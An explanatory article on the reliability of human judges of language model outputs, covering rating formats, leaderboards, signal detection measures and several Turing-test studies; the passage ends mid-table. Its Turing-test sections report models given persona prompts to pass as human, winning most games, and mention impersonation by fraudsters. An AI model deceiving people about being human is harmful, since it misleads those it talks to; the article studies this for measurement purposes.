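# How reliable human judges are when they evaluate language model outputs

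## How people are used to judge model outputs, and what can go wrong

Human evaluation of language models means asking people to judge the text that the models write. A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to answer or continue whatever a user types. Developers and researchers rely on human judges because much of what a model writes, such as a letter of condolence, a meeting summary or advice about a lease, has no answer key. The judges may be paid workers on an online platform, doctors, students or visitors to a chatbot website. Each gives a verdict or a score, which is then used as a measurement. Adding more judges reduces some kinds of error in these measurements but not others.

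### Three formats

In a human-or-machine test, the judge must say whether a conversation partner or the writer of a text is a human or a machine. The idea comes from Alan Turing's imitation game. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) describe the original version in *Beyond pass or fail*. An interrogator exchanges text with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, and at some point a machine takes the man's place. In a modern two-party test, the judge talks to one partner, who may be a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine and must pick the human. Some tests involve no conversation. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, each participant read 96 texts one at a time, half written by people and half by AI, and labeled each as human or AI.

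A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who describe the site in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairs over scores because a large crowd is unlikely to apply one grading standard consistently. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into one strength score per system.

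A judge using a rating scale gives a single answer a number, often from 1 to 5, for some quality such as correctness. Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) used such a scale in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* They asked models why people conduct listening tests. One answer from the German model Luminous Base explained in two sentences that the tests evaluate audio quality, and five judges gave it an average of 3.8 for correctness. Another answer from the same model was just the letters A to E, one to a line, and it averaged 1.4 for correctness and, oddly, 2.6 for readability.

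### Who uses the verdicts

Leaderboards are the most visible use of human judgments. In early September 2026, the top two text models scored 1507 and 1505, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the Arena rankings. The top ten were within about 15 points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a model that leads by 15 points wins about 52% of comparisons.

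Developers care about such gaps. According to Arena's *FAQ*, they enter unreleased models under codenames to see which version people prefer, and the company shares some of the conversations with them without the users' identities. The company, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It also sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million.

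Developers also train models directly on preferences. In direct preference optimization, which Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread*, a model learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. If human judges label the answers and prefer long ones, the resulting model will tend to write long answers.

Human-or-machine tests are mostly used to support public claims. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the psychologist Cameron Jones says, "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans." He concludes that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is a person. The strength of such a warning depends heavily on who the judges were and whether they tended to answer "human" or "machine".

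### Four models under six methods

Popp and colleagues at Fraunhofer tested whether the choice of method changes the result. They took four models, all now long out of date, that ranged from the top to the bottom of a public benchmark in March 2024. Each model answered the listening-test question 20 times, using a short passage from the institute's intranet, and the researchers kept its best and worst answers, which gave them eight texts. Twenty judges then assessed the texts on ten criteria, grouped under honesty and comprehensibility, with five judges using each of the four scoring methods. The researchers also used the two remaining methods, written comments and interviews.

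| Method | What the judge did | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B | Luminous Base | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct quality estimation | Scored each text from 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 2.89 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Agreement with quality criterion | Answered yes, no or "I don't know" for each criterion | 77 | 53 | 51 | 46 |
| AB testing | Compared all 28 pairs of texts | 333 | 226 | 249 | 215 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picked the best and the worst of four texts | 44 | −15 | −23 | −6 |

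GPT-4 came first every time. Second place went to Llama under two methods, to Luminous under AB testing and to Mistral under best-worst scaling. (The paper's text has Mistral last throughout, but the totals in its own appendix put it second under best-worst scaling.)

This reshuffling is limited evidence about the effect of the method. Only 0.17 points on the five-point scale separate second place from fourth, and Popp and colleagues write that five judges per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between models. Each method also had its own five judges, so a difference between methods could be a difference between groups of judges. The order can change when the method and the judges change together, but we can't tell from these results how much of the change is due to the method.

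GPT-4's first place looks firmer, but it depends on the researchers' decision, made before any judging, to average each model's best text with its worst. GPT-4's worst answer was only wordy, while the other models' worst answers were unusable text such as the list of letters. On the best texts alone, GPT-4 would have come last under three of the methods and third under the fourth. Someone who plans to pick the best of several drafts would need a different summary of these scores from someone who will send the first draft unread.

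Comparing pairs also took longer than using the rating scale, at an average of 61 minutes per judge against 26. Three of the five judges who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting. From an effect-size calculation, Popp and colleagues estimated that comparing the four models properly would take 32 judges and €169 with the rating scale, against 299 judges and €3,673 with AB testing. Comparing pairs takes more work partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of texts. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and twenty would make 190.

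### Error that averages out and bias that does not

A judge's score for an answer is roughly a sum of four parts:

score = quality of the answer + bias shared by all judges + bias of this judge + random error

Random error makes a judge's score for the same answer vary, for example from a 4 in the morning to a 3 after lunch. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues point to one source of this error, which is that people are often unsure what they think, making their ratings less reliable. An individual judge's bias is consistent, like that of a teacher who marks everyone down. A shared bias pushes all the judges in the same direction. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of readers who mistake fluency for truth. Laubrock cites another example from human-or-machine tests, where judges treat first-person pronouns and personal anecdotes as signs of a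 human author, although these are poor evidence.

Collecting more scores reduces random error, and using more judges also reduces the effect of their individual biases, but neither removes a bias that all judges share. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that random error has a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, that judges' individual biases have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that all judges score long answers 0.4 points too high. If one judge scores 100 long answers, the random error in the average falls to 1/√100 = 0.1, but that judge's own bias remains in full. If 100 different judges score one answer each, their individual biases partly cancel too, and the typical error from these two sources is √[(1² + 0.5²)/100], or about 0.11. The average is still 0.4 points too high because of the shared bias. Ten thousand judges would not change that, but they would make the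 reported margin of error so small that the result would look certain.

Comparing systems cancels out some judging errors. If every judge scores every system, a harsh judge lowers all the scores and the differences between systems stay the same. A bias that all judges share also cancels out if it raises every system's score equally. Rankings are distorted when a bias favours one system's style over another's, and near the top of a leaderboard even a small bias can do this. If ten models are within 15 Elo points of each other, a shared preference for some stylistic habit that swung two or three votes in a hundred could move the tenth model to first place.

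In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, reliability is how far the same output would get the same score from another judge or on another occasion. Validity is how far the score reflects the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a protocol can be reliable and still invalid, and gives a stable preference for longer answers as an example. Suppose ten judges each compare the same 20 pairs of answers and always choose the longer one. They agree perfectly and would make the same choices next week. If the longer answer is the correct one in 10 of the 20 pairs, they pick correct answers no more often than chance.

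Validity also depends on the claim being made. User satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seems but, as the same review points out, not of whether it is accurate. Sometimes judges do not know what they are supposed to be measuring. In the Fraunhofer interviews, 45% of the judges said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they thought honesty depended on the author's intent. The readability score of 2.6 given to five letters of the alphabet probably has a similar cause, since letters are easy to read.

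### Credulity and the ability to discriminate

A judge who mistakes a machine for a human may have noticed nothing odd, or may have noticed something and given the machine the benefit of the doubt. Credulity is the habit of accepting a speaker as human, or an answer as right, more readily than the evidence warrants. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make uncertain yes-or-no decisions, provides a way to measure credulity separately from the judge's skill.

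The calculation needs two shares. H is the share of machines that the judge calls machines, and F is the share of humans that the judge calls machines. A function called z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, with a share p of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Then

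d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the judge separates machines from humans. The criterion c measures which verdict the judge leans towards, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "machine".

The formulas assume that every text gives the judge an impression of being more or less machine-like. Impressions of human texts form a bell curve, impressions of machine texts form a second curve of the same width to its right, and the judge says "machine" whenever an impression passes some threshold t. If the human curve is centered at 0 and the machine curve at d′, the share of human texts beyond the threshold gives z(F) = −t, and the share of machine texts beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the centers of the curves. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c = t − d′/2, the distance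 of the threshold from the midpoint between the centers.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* has a toy example with shares of 80% and 40%, which give a d′ of about 1.1. The next example has two judges with a lower d′.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Machine passes as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0 | 40% |
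| Judge B | 30% | 15% | −0.52 | −1.04 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 70% |

The same machine can pass as human 40% of the time with judge A and 70% of the time with judge B, even if both judges are equally good at telling machines from humans. The pass rates differ because B needs stronger evidence before calling anyone a machine, which also means B mistakes fewer humans for machines.

We could not have seen this from the pass rate alone. A third judge who labeled 30% of the machines and 30% of the humans as machines would also let the machine pass 70% of the time, but with a d′ of zero. We can distinguish that judge from B only by F, so we can't learn much about a machine from a test that includes no humans.

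Whether B's leaning is a fault depends on what B has reason to expect. If humans and machines are equally common and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is c = 0. If humans are more common, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the ratio of humans to machines, divided by d′. B's criterion of 0.78 would therefore be best if about 60% of partners were human. Because the text provides only weak evidence when d′ is as low as 0.51, a fairly small difference in expectation justifies a large difference in verdicts.

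A bias towards answering "human" applies to all texts alike, as Laubrock points out, so it cannot by itself make machines seem more human than humans do. That requires a d′ below zero, which means that machine texts tend to strike judges as more human than human texts do. A general bias also cannot explain which partner judges choose in the three-party test, because they must pick exactly one as the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Jones and Bergen, reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so something other than a general readiness to say "human" influenced their choices.

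Published values of c need care for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues showed their judges two answers at a time, so their c measures a tendency to choose the first or the second answer. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a study of artificial voices, counts human voices correctly judged human as hits, so a negative c in that study means a tendency to answer "human".

The same arithmetic works for judges who check answers for mistakes. H becomes the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong, and F becomes the share of right answers that the judge marks as wrong. A checker with judge B's figures would rarely reject a right answer but would miss 70% of the wrong ones.

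## Running a blind human-or-machine test and reading its result

People usually quote the result of a human-or-machine test as one percentage, the share of judges who took the machine for a human. The meaning of that percentage depends on choices the organizers made beforehand: whether each judge would talk to one partner or two, how long the conversations would last, what the judges could ask, which weaker system to include as a check, and what would count as a pass.

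### One partner or two

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the two-party format. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for online studies. Each judge talked to one partner for five minutes, then gave a verdict. The judges said "human" after 67% of the conversations with people, 54% of those with GPT-4, 50% of those with GPT-3.5 and 22% of those with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed because 54% is not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance.

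The comparison with 50% is a problem because a judge who can't tell humans from machines will call the machine human half the time only if they call everyone human half the time. These judges called people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. They called GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time (H) and people machines 33% of the time (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.34. If they had kept the same d′ but called 90% of people human, GPT-4's pass rate would have been 83%.

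In a three-party test, generosity doesn't help the machine, because the judge must pick one of the two partners. The format also has its own formula for skill. On the bell-curve model from the previous section, the judge picks as the human whichever partner leaves the less machine-like impression, and a general readiness to see humans everywhere drops out because it shifts both impressions equally. The difference between the two impressions follows a bell curve centered at d′. Its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1, because it combines the random variation of two impressions. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, so z(accuracy) = d′/√2, or

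d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

A d′ of 0.34 corresponds to an accuracy of about 59% in a three-party game, which implies that GPT-4 would have won about 41% of such games against the same judges, regardless of how readily they answered "human".

A drawback of the three-party format is that the result depends on the other human. A bored participant who types "idk" to every question lets the machine win, and in 2024 Jones and Bergen gave this as a reason for using two parties. Tests can also use larger groups. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and each participant both judged the others and was judged by them.

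### Time and questions

Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning in 1950, and many later organizers have adopted that limit. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Judges who had to tell a computer from a human took 14 minutes on average. Only four of the study's 74 games, some of which had no computer, ended within five minutes.

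Judges evidently want more than five minutes, but it's unclear whether the extra time makes them more accurate. Temtsin and colleagues found no link between the length of a game and whether the verdict was correct. However, their judges chose when to stop. A judge who spots the machine at once stops early and a puzzled one carries on, so long games could look no more accurate than short ones even if extra time helps. To measure the effect of a time limit, organizers have to impose different limits on different judges.

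A test's length in minutes is also a poor measure of how much evidence a judge gets. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and judges asked only five questions on average. A typical five-minute chat in Jones and Bergen's later three-party study had eight messages, or about four exchanges, so judges in the long Finnish games got about as many answers as judges in the short American ones.

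In all three of these projects, judges could ask whatever they wanted. Restricting the questions usually makes it easier for the machine to pass. When the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, began in 1991, judges had to stick to a single topic chosen by their conversation partner. But some tests would be too easy for judges without a restriction. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked judges to recognize a particular friend or colleague while somebody else, or a language model, imitated that person. A question about last year's birthday present would have exposed the impostor, so the researchers set topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The results apply to conversations of that kind, and a personal question might still expose an impostor who passed the test.

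### A control system and a rule for passing

If judges do no better than chance against a new model, either the model is convincing or the judges weren't trying. Including a weak system as a control helps separate these explanations. Jones and Bergen use ELIZA, and they count a model as passing only if the same judges identify ELIZA as a machine more often than chance.

ELIZA is so crude that identifying it as a machine shows only that the test can detect a large difference. Its success rate is also not a clean measure of gullibility, because some judges picked it as the human for being sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. A more demanding control would be a system that people identify correctly perhaps 60% or 65% of the time, though the organizers would have to establish that figure first.

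The rule for passing has caused more confusion than any other choice. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Some organizers turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. The University of Reading used that rule in 2014 when it announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Both Wellyanto and colleagues and Temtsin and colleagues point out that Turing's figure was a forecast, not a criterion. It is also a very low bar. In the three-party study described below, the Prolific judges picked ELIZA as the human in 20 of its 73 games, two short of 30%.

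Turing proposed comparing two games. In the first, a judge tries to tell a man from a woman, and in the second, a machine takes the man's place. The machine does well if judges are wrong as often as they were with the man. Few researchers run both games, and most now use a benchmark of 50%, the error rate expected from guessing.

In practice, organizers usually test whether the machine's win rate is *significantly* below 50%, and pass the machine if it isn't. The fewer games they run, the easier it is to pass. In a ten-game test, a machine that wins only two games passes, because its win rate is not significantly below 50% at the usual 5% level (the one-sided p-value is 0.055). ELIZA, with its overall win rate of 23%, would pass a ten-game test about 70% of the time.

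### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) reports the best-known three-party result. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 psychology students in San Diego, then repeated it with 158 Prolific workers. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before choosing. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

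The models played under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results are for a strong combination rather than a typical one.

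In January 2026, the researchers registered a replication with 15-minute games, which 205 Prolific workers completed. It used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
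| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The figures are win rates, so guessing would produce 50%. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The claim "GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" therefore leaves out an important condition, the page of instructions that determines whether the model passes. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the persona into the model. That is a fair answer if the question is whether a fraudster could use such a model, because a fraudster would write the prompt.

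The results also depended on who judged, and students identified every machine more accurately than Prolific workers did. LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its games with students and 65% with Prolific workers.

In the longer games, judges were still no better than chance against either language model. They may have done slightly better than in the five-minute games, because among Prolific workers LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%, but neither drop is large enough to rule out luck. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the extra time, because the model changed too.

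### Reading a 73% win rate

If GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, the judges were right in 27% of them. The formula then gives

d′ = √2 × z(0.27) = 1.41 × (−0.61) ≈ −0.87

A negative d′, as before, means that the machine seemed more human than the humans did. This one is surprisingly large in absolute terms, larger than the 0.51 of judges A and B in the previous section. Sampling error doesn't explain its size, because with 254 games the range for d′ is about −1.1 to −0.6.

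The judges were responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer 73% of the time. If the machine had been indistinguishable from a human, reversing the verdicts would not have changed their accuracy.

Jones and Bergen answer this objection by saying that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a successful machine may simply resemble a person who comes across well. This has some merit, because GPT-4.5 played a single character against a whole population, and a lively 19-year-old facing the same opponents might also have won most games. Jones and Bergen add that the human partners might have caught up if told to play an introverted teenager who uses slang. But the study shows only that people in short text conversations will usually pick this machine over a stranger,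 not that the two are indistinguishable. A win rate so far from 50% suggests that something in the machine's messages could give it away.

### A test in which nearly everyone caught the machine

Temtsin and colleagues found the opposite at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They aimed to follow Turing's paper as closely as possible, so they ran both of his games, with 37 judges in each. Each judge sat alone with two laptops, one for each partner. In the computer game, the judge finished by sticking a note that read "HUMAN" on one laptop and "COMPUTER" on the other. Of the 37 judges, 36 (97%) correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the computer. In the other game, only 16 of 37 (43%) could tell the man from the woman, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's criterion.

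| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4-Turbo | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Prompt | Slangy, introverted young person, chosen after trials | Student who answers in formal language, with some errors | Casual Finnish adult, in a prompt that the model wrote |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | No limit, 14 minutes on average | No limit, about five questions |
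| Judges | US students and Prolific workers | Students and others at one university, no AI specialists | People from a Finnish university's participant database |
| Correct verdicts | 27% | 97% | 47% |

Temtsin and colleagues attribute their different result to the lack of a time limit, but half of their judges finished within 12 minutes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with later evidence that judges given a full 15 minutes could not identify LLaMa or GPT-5 as machines.

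The prompt is a likelier explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, use no more than two sentences, and rarely ask a question back. Few students chat like that. Jones and Bergen's results show how much such instructions matter, since their judges were right about GPT-4o, a later model, 79% of the time when it had no persona. The prompt also instructed the model to imitate typing by waiting before it answered, but a language model cannot delay its own replies. Jones and Bergen had their software delay each message according to its length. If the New Zealand software did not do the same, judges could have identified the machine by its speed alone.

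The model and the judges differed too. GPT-4-Turbo is much older than the other models in the table. The judges practiced with the equipment at least twice, and they were looking for a fellow member of their university, which may have helped them, as it may have helped the students in San Diego. No one has changed these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. A 97% detection rate for GPT-4-Turbo under that prompt is not evidence about the models people use now.

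### Seventeen correct verdicts out of 36

Segersven and Henttonen expected judges to identify the machine more often than chance, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They registered this prediction in advance, along with the rule that the model would pass if the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance.

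The researchers described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions, so that their skill at prompting would not affect the result. They added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human's. The judge saw both answers at the same time, so neither length nor speed could reveal which was the machine's. The researchers acknowledge that matching the length may have helped the model.

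Thirty-six judges finished. Seventeen gave a correct final verdict and 16 gave an incorrect one. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because those judges had marked themselves as uncertain. The model passed under the registered rule, and the paper's title states that a language model "passes the Turing Test in Finland".

How much can 36 verdicts tell us? The standard error of a share p from n verdicts is √[p(1 − p)/n], which here is √(0.47 × 0.53/36), or 0.083. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 64%. Wilson's formula, which works better in small samples, gives 32% to 63%. (Leaving out the three undecided judges moves the interval up to between 35% and 67%.)

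An accuracy of 63% would mean a d′ of about 0.47. These results are therefore compatible with judges who have no skill, judges who have a modest but useful amount, and judges who tend to mistake human text for machine text and vice versa. With 36 yes-or-no verdicts, at least 25 must be correct to beat chance at the 5% level, so if judges were really right 65% of the time, the test would fail to detect their skill about two times in three.

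The study also had no weak control system. The judges' accuracy on single questions did vary with the kind of clue they relied on, which suggests they were trying. The study is good evidence against the prediction that Finnish judges would catch the machine easily, as the judges in New Zealand had, but weak evidence that they can't catch it at all.

Wellyanto and colleagues had a similar result and described it more cautiously. Judges chose the real person over the language model in 13 of 20 rounds (65%, with a confidence interval of 43% to 82%), which is not significantly different from chance. The researchers noted that they had only enough rounds to detect large effects, and they called the figure suggestive.

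### Testing for equivalence

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. To show that judges *can't* tell a machine from a human, a researcher needs to start from the opposite assumption, that they can. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to do this with a method from drug research, where a company may need to show that a generic drug works as well as the original.

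No experiment can prove that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter. For a three-party test, we might decide that an accuracy between 40% and 60% is close enough to guessing. The researcher then carries out two one-sided tests. One asks whether the data contradict an accuracy of 60% or more, and the other whether they contradict an accuracy of 40% or less. If both answers are yes, the judges' accuracy is equivalent to guessing within those bounds. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe a shortcut, which is to compute a 90% confidence interval and see whether all of it lies inside the bounds. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error.)

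The published counts allow this check for the main results. The intervals below use Wilson's formula.

| Machine and judges | Accuracy | 90% interval | Clearly below 60%? | Clearly between 40% and 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, 5 min, both groups | 27% | 23–32% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa, persona, 5 min, students | 55% | 47–62% | No | No |
| LLaMa, persona, 15 min, Prolific | 44% | 38–51% | Yes | No |
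| GPT-5, persona, 15 min, Prolific | 41% | 34–47% | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 47% | 34–61% | No | No |

None of these machines meets the standard for indistinguishability. GPT-4.5's result is far outside the bounds, on the side where judges prefer the machine. The Finnish interval is too wide and extends past both bounds.

The weaker claim that people can't reliably spot the machine needs only one of the two tests, the one showing that accuracy is below 60%. That is enough for anyone worried about impersonation, because it doesn't matter to them whether people do worse than guessing. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the 15-minute LLaMa all pass this test, so the evidence doesn't rest on a failure to find a difference.

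Researchers choose the bounds by judgment, so they can get the result they want by choosing bounds that favor it. With bounds of 35% and 65%, LLaMa would count as equivalent both with the students and in the 15-minute games. But an accuracy of 65% means a d′ of 0.54, so a model could count as equivalent even when judges can tell the difference some of the time. This is why Tomek and colleagues want researchers to state their bounds prominently and justify them. Researchers should also set the bounds before they see the data.

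Benchmarks need the same care. The result of Temtsin and colleagues' man-and-woman game was 43%, which was not significantly different from 50%, so they suggest that later experimenters could skip that game and use 50%. But the 43% was 16 out of 37, which is compatible with anything from 29% to 59%. That uncertainty made no difference for a machine that 97% of judges caught, but it could change the result for one that half of them catch.

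Narrow bounds require many judges. If the true accuracy is 50% and each judge plays one game, a version of Lakens's sample-size formula for a single percentage gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / Δ²

where Δ is the distance from 50% to either bound, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate of each test, and 1.282 gives the study an 80% chance of success. Bounds of 40% and 60% take about 215 judges, six times as many as finished the Finnish test. Bounds of 45% and 55% take about 860.

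## The cues judges use to tell machine text from human text

Judges can fail to tell machine text from human text because the machine text contains no clues to its origin, or because they miss or misread the clues it does contain. The score looks the same in both cases, but better judges would help only in the second.

Psychologists describe the problem with Egon Brunswik's lens model. A judge cannot see who wrote a text and has to infer it from cues such as spelling or tone. Each cue has some validity, meaning how well it predicts the author, and each judge gives it some weight. Laubrock uses the model to distinguish texts that lack valid cues from texts whose valid cues the judge ignores or reads backwards. A d′ clearly below zero, as with GPT-4.5, suggests that judges are reading valid cues backwards.

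### Clues present, clues used and clues reported

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment to measure these things separately. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding and explain in writing what a character was thinking. The researchers collected explanations from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, kept only those that earned full marks, and paired each machine answer with a human answer about the same story. They recruited 3,824 people to judge one pair each. About half the judges saw GPT-4's answers and the rest saw GPT-5's. Within each group, half had to identify the human's answer and half the AI's. All the judges then explained their choice.

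The researchers call the clues present in the text *encoding*. They scored every answer on 12 features that judges had mentioned in their explanations, such as length, typos, punctuation and redundancy. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the human's answer in each pair from the differences between the two answers. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs.

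People did much worse. With GPT-5's answers, their d′ was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human, or roughly 65% and 55% correct. (Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ as z(H) − z(F) directly from choices between two answers, which gives values √2 times as large as the three-party formula in the previous section. On that scale the figures are about 0.54 and 0.19.)

The comparison favors the classifier because it had learned from labeled pairs, while each person made a single judgment without training. But when the researchers used GPT-5 as a judge, it had no labeled examples either, and its d′ was about 2 in both tasks. So the text contained plenty of clues that most people failed to use well.

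To find out which clues the judges used, or the *readout*, the researchers trained a second regression to predict the judges' choices from the same 12 features. This gave them two lists of weights, one for predicting the true author and one for predicting the verdict. They compared the lists with cosine similarity:

cos(e, r) = Σ eᵢrᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the weight of feature i in predicting the author, and rᵢ is its weight in predicting the verdict. *Alignment* is the cosine between the two sets of weights, and *overlap* is the cosine between their absolute values. Overlap therefore measures whether judges rely on the informative features, while alignment also measures whether they read those features in the right direction.

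Suppose (the numbers are invented) typos have a weight of 3 towards "human" and punctuation a weight of 4 towards "AI", so e = (3, −4). A judge with weights of (−3, −4) uses the right features but treats typos as a sign of AI text. The overlap is (9 + 16)/25 = 1, but the alignment is only (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for judges who looked for the AI's answer and the second is for those who looked for the human's.

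| | People judging GPT-4 | People judging GPT-5 | GPT-5 judging GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.36 / 1.10 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 2.09 / 2.01 |
| Overlap, clues present and used | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Alignment, clues present and used | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Overlap, clues used and reported | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.64 |

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges used this clue correctly. Length was a much weaker clue to GPT-5, whose answers stood out for dense punctuation and a lack of typos. Judges made little use of those features and still gave weight to length. When they looked for the human's answer, their overlap of 0.57 was no better than random shuffling of the features would produce. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people used rules of thumb that suited older models. This is plausible, but different people judged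 the two models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether anyone failed to adjust to the newer one.

GPT-4 was a worse judge than people. Its d′ was 0.79 when it looked for the AI but −1.11 when it looked for the human, because it tended to choose the longer answer in both tasks.

The wording of the task affected people too. They did better when the researchers asked them to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though finding either one identifies the other. Jones and Bergen's three-party judges had to pick the human, and they might have scored somewhat higher if asked to pick the machine.

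The third level, *meta-readout*, is what judges can report about the clues they used. In the GPT-4 experiment, people's explanations matched their choices fairly well, with an alignment of 0.64 when they looked for the AI and 0.62 when they looked for the human. GPT-5's alignment was only 0.30. It named many of the features that predicted its choices but was sometimes wrong about their direction. For example, it described detail as a sign of AI but treated it as a sign of a human when choosing.

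Because each person judged only one pair, all these weights describe the group and not any individual. If half the judges took typos as a sign of human writing and half took them as a sign of machine writing, the two effects would cancel out and the group would seem to ignore typos. The match between explanations and choices is also a match between group averages. Even when researchers collect many judgments from each person, a mismatch between that person's explanations and choices is hard to interpret. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists three possible causes: the judge lacks insight, the judge is inconsistent, or the researchers measured different cues from the ones the judge had in mind.

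### Shared rules that are wrong

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found a similar problem with much weaker models in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, even when they received immediate feedback or a bonus for accuracy.

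The judges' verdicts agreed slightly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so they weren't guessing at random. Since the verdicts were rarely more accurate than chance, the agreement must have come largely from shared rules that didn't work. The researchers looked for these rules by comparing the features that predicted an "AI" verdict with those that predicted an AI author.

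| Feature of the text | Odds that judges call it AI | Odds that it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
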